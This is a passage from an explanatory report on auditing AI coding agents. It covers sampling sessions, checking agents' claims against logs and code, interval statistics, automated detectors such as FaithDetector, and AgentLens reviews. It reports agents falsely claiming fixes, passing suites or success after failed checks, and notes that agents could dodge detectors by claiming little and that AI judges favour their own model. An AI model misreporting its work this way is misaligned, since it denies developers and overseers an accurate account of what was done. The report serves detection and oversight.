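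More warnings don't necessarily mean more failures. Many warnings concern style or complexity, and a growing project usually collects more of them even if the quality of its code stays the same. A company comparing warning counts should report warnings per 1,000 lines as well as the total, and check how many warnings developers later remove. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which 22.7% of the static-analysis issues that agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Developers had fixed the rest or deleted the code that contained them.

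Xia and Miller also followed projects month by month. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of a month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. That would raise the share of corrective commits from, for example, 20% to about 21.3%. The increase in odds was about the same when they counted only people's commits, which suggests that people did some of the extra repair work.

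That analysis adjusted for each project's usual rate of corrective commits and for the number of commits, but Xia and Miller describe no adjustment for the calendar month. Agents' share of the code generally grows over time, so anything else that increased bug fixing during the year could produce the same pattern. The analysis also uses the same commit labels as their line-by-line comparison, so it can't independently confirm that result.

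The software company that doubled its pull requests had a flat revert rate, but warnings or small repairs could still have risen, since neither often leads to a revert. None of these studies assigned agents to projects at random, so the teams that used agents most may have been the ones already growing quickly or cutting back on review.

Xia and Miller found that for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, the rate of change in agent code relative to human code was about 6% higher. The result was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. It also covers every kind of change, so it doesn't show that the unreviewed code contained more defects. Projects that merge quickly and revise later would produce the same result, even if their developers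 caught every fault.

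## Auditing agent work by sample

An audit takes a random sample of agent sessions and has people check whether each agent did the work it reported. An audit costs far more per session than a passive metric, but a few hundred sessions are enough to estimate how often a company's agents misreport their work.

### Choosing the sessions

The audit starts with a list of every session in a period, such as a quarter, including those whose code nobody committed. Logs attached to commits would miss those sessions, so the company should collect logs from the agent software itself. With Claude Code, the company has to turn on the recording of prompts and reports before the period begins.

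*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to this kind of work from the UK AI Security Institute and several research groups. Its preparation step includes removing incomplete runs, which makes sense when testing a model. An audit of everyday work has to keep them, because a developer may have abandoned a session after discovering that the agent's report was false.

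Auditors then sort the sessions by task type and by how much human review the work received, and draw sessions at random within each group. Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately oversampling rare but important cases. In this invented example, the company reads 200 of its 2,000 sessions:

| Group | Sessions | Sampled | Reports with an unfaithful claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged after human review | 1,400 | 80 | 20 (25%) |
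| Merged without human review | 400 | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Abandoned | 200 | 40 | 24 (60%) |

Dividing the 76 unfaithful reports by 200 gives 38%, which is too high because the sample contains extra sessions from the two worst groups. The company should weight each group's rate by its share of all sessions: 0.7 × 25% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 31.5%. If it had left out the abandoned sessions, it would have got 28.3%.

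An auditor can split each group further into bug fixes, new features and documentation, as long as enough sessions remain in each part. Five sessions are too few to give a useful rate.

### Checking a report

The auditor splits each report into claims that can be checked separately. "I fixed the login bug, added three tests and ran the full suite, which passes" contains four claims: the bug is fixed, there are three new tests, the agent ran the whole suite, and the suite passes. Yang and colleagues tested their detector on reports that contained, on average, about six claims that could be checked against the records.

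The auditor needs different records to check different claims. The diff, which lists the lines added and removed, shows whether there are three new tests. The command log shows whether the agent ran the full suite and whether it did so after its last edit. The auditor finds out whether the suite passes by running it again on the same version of the code.

The evidence also has to be about the right version of the code. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code didn't contain it. The log shows a successful push, so an auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the times.

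Rerunning the tests can't verify every claim that code works. Another agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all received the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a key made of several columns, the code stopped before it created the indexes. To find this bug, an auditor would have to read the code or test it with such a table.

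Auditors should agree on rules for borderline claims before they start. Yang and colleagues didn't call a claim unfaithful just because the agent hadn't tested it. They also accepted the normal effects of a successful command, such as a package installation creating its usual lock file.

Some claims will remain unresolved, and the company should report how many. If 60 of 200 reports contain an unfaithful claim and 20 others contain a claim that nobody could settle, the rate for the sample is between 30% and 40%.

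A second person should judge perhaps a fifth of the reports without seeing the first person's verdicts. Yang and colleagues instead had a second person check the first person's verdicts, which is quicker, but people who see a verdict may accept a mistake they wouldn't have made themselves.

Raw agreement can overstate how consistently two auditors judge claims when most of the claims are faithful. Suppose two auditors judge 100 claims, each marks 20 as unfaithful, and they agree on 92. If each had marked 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, which here is (92 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.75. The eight disagreements are worth discussing because they usually reveal a rule that needs clearer wording.

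A language model can do some of the preparation for an audit. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzes 1,794 command-line agent sessions. A model drafted the labels and collected evidence for them, then two people read each complete session and made the final decisions.

Reading the session log can also help an auditor find faults in the code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a new way of converting data and assumed that the new code would still use developers' custom conversion rules. An AI reviewer found this assumption in the log, tested it, and discovered that the new code ignored a custom rule.

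On average, AI reviewers in that study found 23.0% of the known problems when they had the code but no session log, 25.9% with the full log, and 30.4% with the log organized as a map linked to the evidence. A model had identified the known problems by comparing each agent's code with a reference solution. Human reviewers might do better or worse, but these reviewers missed more than two-thirds of the problems even with the map, so a session that passes an audit may still contain faulty code.

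### Following the work for 90 days

Auditors should follow the sampled tasks for 90 days and record any resulting fixes or incidents. Someone has to read each possible fix, because in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, most later fixes to the same files did not repair the agent's change.

The follow-up shows whether the audit's verdicts predict which tasks will need a fix. Suppose six of the 60 tasks with an unfaithful report needed a fix, compared with seven of the other 140. The rates are 10% and 5%, but with so few fixes the difference could easily be due to chance, so the company should combine several quarters of data before drawing a conclusion.

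Ninety days is too short to find most hidden defects. In the earlier example, 34 of the 40 defects were still in the code after 90 days.

### How many sessions to read

For a simple random sample of n reports in which a share p is unfaithful, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Yang and colleagues found that 162 of 435 reports were unfaithful, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 42%. At the same rate, a sample of 100 reports would give an interval of 28% to 47%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many reports.

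Detecting a change requires reading more reports than estimating a single rate does. If the true rate falls from 37% to 27%, a company needs about 340 reports from each period to have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. An audit of 100 reports a quarter can reveal a serious problem, but it will usually miss a moderate improvement.

A sample with no unfaithful reports can still come from a set that contains some. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding none in n reports is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 5.8%, a sample of 50 still has a 5% chance of containing none, so a clean sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same rate.

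This assumes that the auditors catch every unfaithful report. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 50 is consistent with a rate as high as about 7%. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, also allowed for missed faults when they planned a search for faulty tests. To rule out a rate of 5% or more, they needed about 75 clean sessions if human reviewers caught 80% of the faults, or about 120 if an automated scanner caught half.

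A check that can't detect a problem will miss it no matter how many sessions it covers. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A language model also wrote notes about possible bugs, but the gate never used them.

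All these calculations treat reports as independent. If a few developers ran most of the sessions, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated, and the company should cluster the standard errors by developer, as the survival studies did by repository.

### Automated checking with FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check reports automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and receives the complete report and the session records that precede it, but not the user's later objections. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each one, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, giving an excerpt and a reason.

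They ran it on 419 reports that people had already annotated. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The final scores cover 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims that it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
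| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of claim, so the more common kind doesn't dominate the result. A detector that called every one of these claims faithful would be right 79% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

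These scores imply that FaithDetector caught about 420 of roughly 485 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms. The simple question caught about 290 and raised nearly 80. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, and the simple question missed it.

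The results are promising, but the same team wrote the detector, the annotation rules and the test. Yang and colleagues excluded the sessions they had used for development, but all the reports came from SWE-chat. They also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. A one-sentence question is a weak baseline, so a more detailed prompt might narrow the 13-point gap. Nobody has tested FaithDetector on a company's private code.

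A company also can't apply these scores directly to whole reports. FaithDetector wrongly flags about 2.2% of faithful claims. If a report contains six faithful claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.978⁶, or about 13%. To estimate the share of unfaithful reports, the company has to measure the detector's accuracy on whole reports.

### Correcting the flagged share

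Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful reports that a detector flags, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of faithful reports that it leaves alone. If a company knows both, it can estimate the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 40% of reports as unfaithful, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of unfaithful reports is (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 41%. In 1,000 reports, about 412 are unfaithful. The detector catches 371 of them and wrongly flags 29 of the 588 faithful reports, for a total of 400 flags.

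The missed reports and false alarms nearly cancel out here, but they often don't. If the same detector flags 8% of reports, the true share is 3.5%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms.

The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by checking some reports by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty in those estimates in the interval. If the detector reads 1,000 reports and people check 200 of them, the estimate of 41% has an interval of about 36% to 47%. The 200 human verdicts alone would give about 34% to 48%. The other 800 reports narrow the interval only slightly, so the detector may be more useful for directing auditors to suspicious claims.

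Even a fairly large check leaves some doubt about a detector's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to a model that compared reviewers' comments on scientific papers. The model recognized 61 of 70 matching pairs, a sensitivity of 87%, but with 70 pairs the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 77% to 93%.

The correction fails if the detector flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It is also unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

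It can also mislead a company comparing two agents. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 on agent A's reports but only 0.60 on agent B's, which are vaguer, and a specificity of 0.95 on both. Agent A misreports 30% of its work and agent B 35%. If the company measures the detector's accuracy on agent A alone and uses it for both, it will estimate 30% for A and 23% for B, and choose agent B even though it misreports more.

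*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, when an AI judge graded two models' answers to exam questions. The company should therefore check reports from every agent by hand and repeat the check when an agent or the detector changes.

### AgentLens and reviews of whole sessions

An agent can report its work truthfully but still ignore instructions or waste the developer's time. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models, rather than human experts, write reviews of the whole session. The researchers work at Explyt, which makes a coding assistant and tests it with AgentLens every night.

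AgentLens gives each agent 16 programming tasks, and another model plays the user. Each task runs once with a relaxed user and once with a rude one, for a total of 32 sessions. Where possible, software checks the result, for example by running tests or confirming that the agent left certain files alone. A language model then scores each session on its result, instruction-following, avoidable mistakes, tool use and pleasantness, and cites evidence for each score.

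Written reviews can explain results that a score alone would misrepresent. Kimi K2.6 came last in the ranking, but according to the reviews, most of its failures came from errors in the format of its commands. Podivilov and colleagues attribute these errors to a fault at the service supplying the model. Of the 32 reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 13 also described overstated or unverifiable claims about checks, including claims of success after a check had failed.

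These reviews need human checking too. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same sessions, which the two models had produced, they disagreed about the winner in 23% of comparisons. Each judge chose its own model in 18% of comparisons and the other's in 5%. Podivilov and colleagues say that in small, informal trials the AI judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but they haven't published a formal study.

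AgentLens can run two versions of an agent on identical tasks, so it is good for deciding whether an update made the agent worse. It can't show how often agents mislead a company's own developers, because its tasks are fixed and its users are simulated. A sample audit can estimate that, but its results are harder to compare over time because the mix of tasks changes from quarter to quarter.

An unrelated system with the same name appears in *AgentLens* (2026), a paper about agents that pass tests by luck. The system compares each session with earlier successful solutions to the same task. Most everyday work has no such solutions.

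### Using passive metrics alongside an audit

Passive metrics are still useful to a company that audits its agents. They show sudden changes within days, while an audit takes weeks. The company can also use them to compare two versions of a tool if it randomly assigns the versions to similar users over the same period, as JetBrains did with its suggestion filter. DX's *AI acceptance rate*, a 2025 post by a company that measures developer productivity, limits the metric's use to evaluating tools and early experiments.

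Metrics can also help auditors decide where to look, for example at changes with unusually many commits or at large pull requests merged within minutes. The company should keep sessions chosen this way separate from the random sample. If auditors choose 50 suspicious sessions and find false claims in 25, that doesn't mean half of all sessions contain false claims.

When two metrics move together, there is usually more than one explanation, and a small audit can help decide between them.

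| Pattern | Possible explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rises while review time falls | The agent writes better code, or developers check it less | Have reviewers test random commits from before and after, without knowing the dates |
| Acceptance rate jumps overnight | Suggestions improved, or the counting or approval rules changed | Read the release notes and recalculate the rate from people's decisions only |
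| Merge rate rises along with abandoned sessions | Pull requests improved, or developers discard more failed attempts first | Audit a sample of all sessions |
| Churn falls while output doubles | New code needs less correction, or nobody has found the faults | Count reviewed changes, and follow a sample for 90 days |
| Users object less often | Agents make fewer mistakes, or users believe more false reports | Audit sessions in which nobody objected |
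| Unfaithful claims fall after a detector arrives | Reports became more accurate, or vaguer | Count the claims in each report and look for missing information |

The last pattern matters if a company rewards agents or their vendors for low detection rates, because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing truthful, exaggerated and overcautious reports of the same work.

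### Cost, privacy and work without tests

Most of the cost is people's time. If each report takes 40 minutes to check, 200 reports take 133 hours, and having a second person judge 40 of them adds 27 hours. The total is about four weeks' work for one person each quarter. A smaller company could read 75 reports, with a second person judging 15, in about 60 hours. Automated review also costs money. Podivilov and colleagues say that one run of their 32 sessions can cost more than $100 with an expensive model.

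Auditors can save time by checking the most important claims first, such as those about security or deployment. If they skip minor claims, they should do so in every report and describe the result as the rate of serious false claims.

Session logs can contain passwords, customers' data and remarks that developers never expected a manager to read. SWE-chat's creators used one program to remove personal information and another to delete passwords and access keys, according to Yang and colleagues. For some of its test tasks, Explyt turned consenting users' chats into anonymous summaries and worked only from those. Auditors can't work only from summaries, because they have to compare the report with the exact commands. The company can limit access to a few auditors, delete the logs after the 90-day follow-up and publish results by agent and task type rather than by developer. If developers expect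 the audit to count against them, they may move their riskiest work to tools that the company doesn't log.

Auditors can't always rerun the tests, because the original database or outside service may have changed. They should therefore check sessions within days and save the exact version of the code. Other work, such as documentation, may have no tests, but an auditor can still check ten factual statements from a new guide against the code, or ask a colleague who doesn't know the project to follow the installation instructions. The guide's clarity and choice of topics are matters of judgment, so two people should rate them independently, and the company should report those ratings apart from the rate of unfaithful claims.
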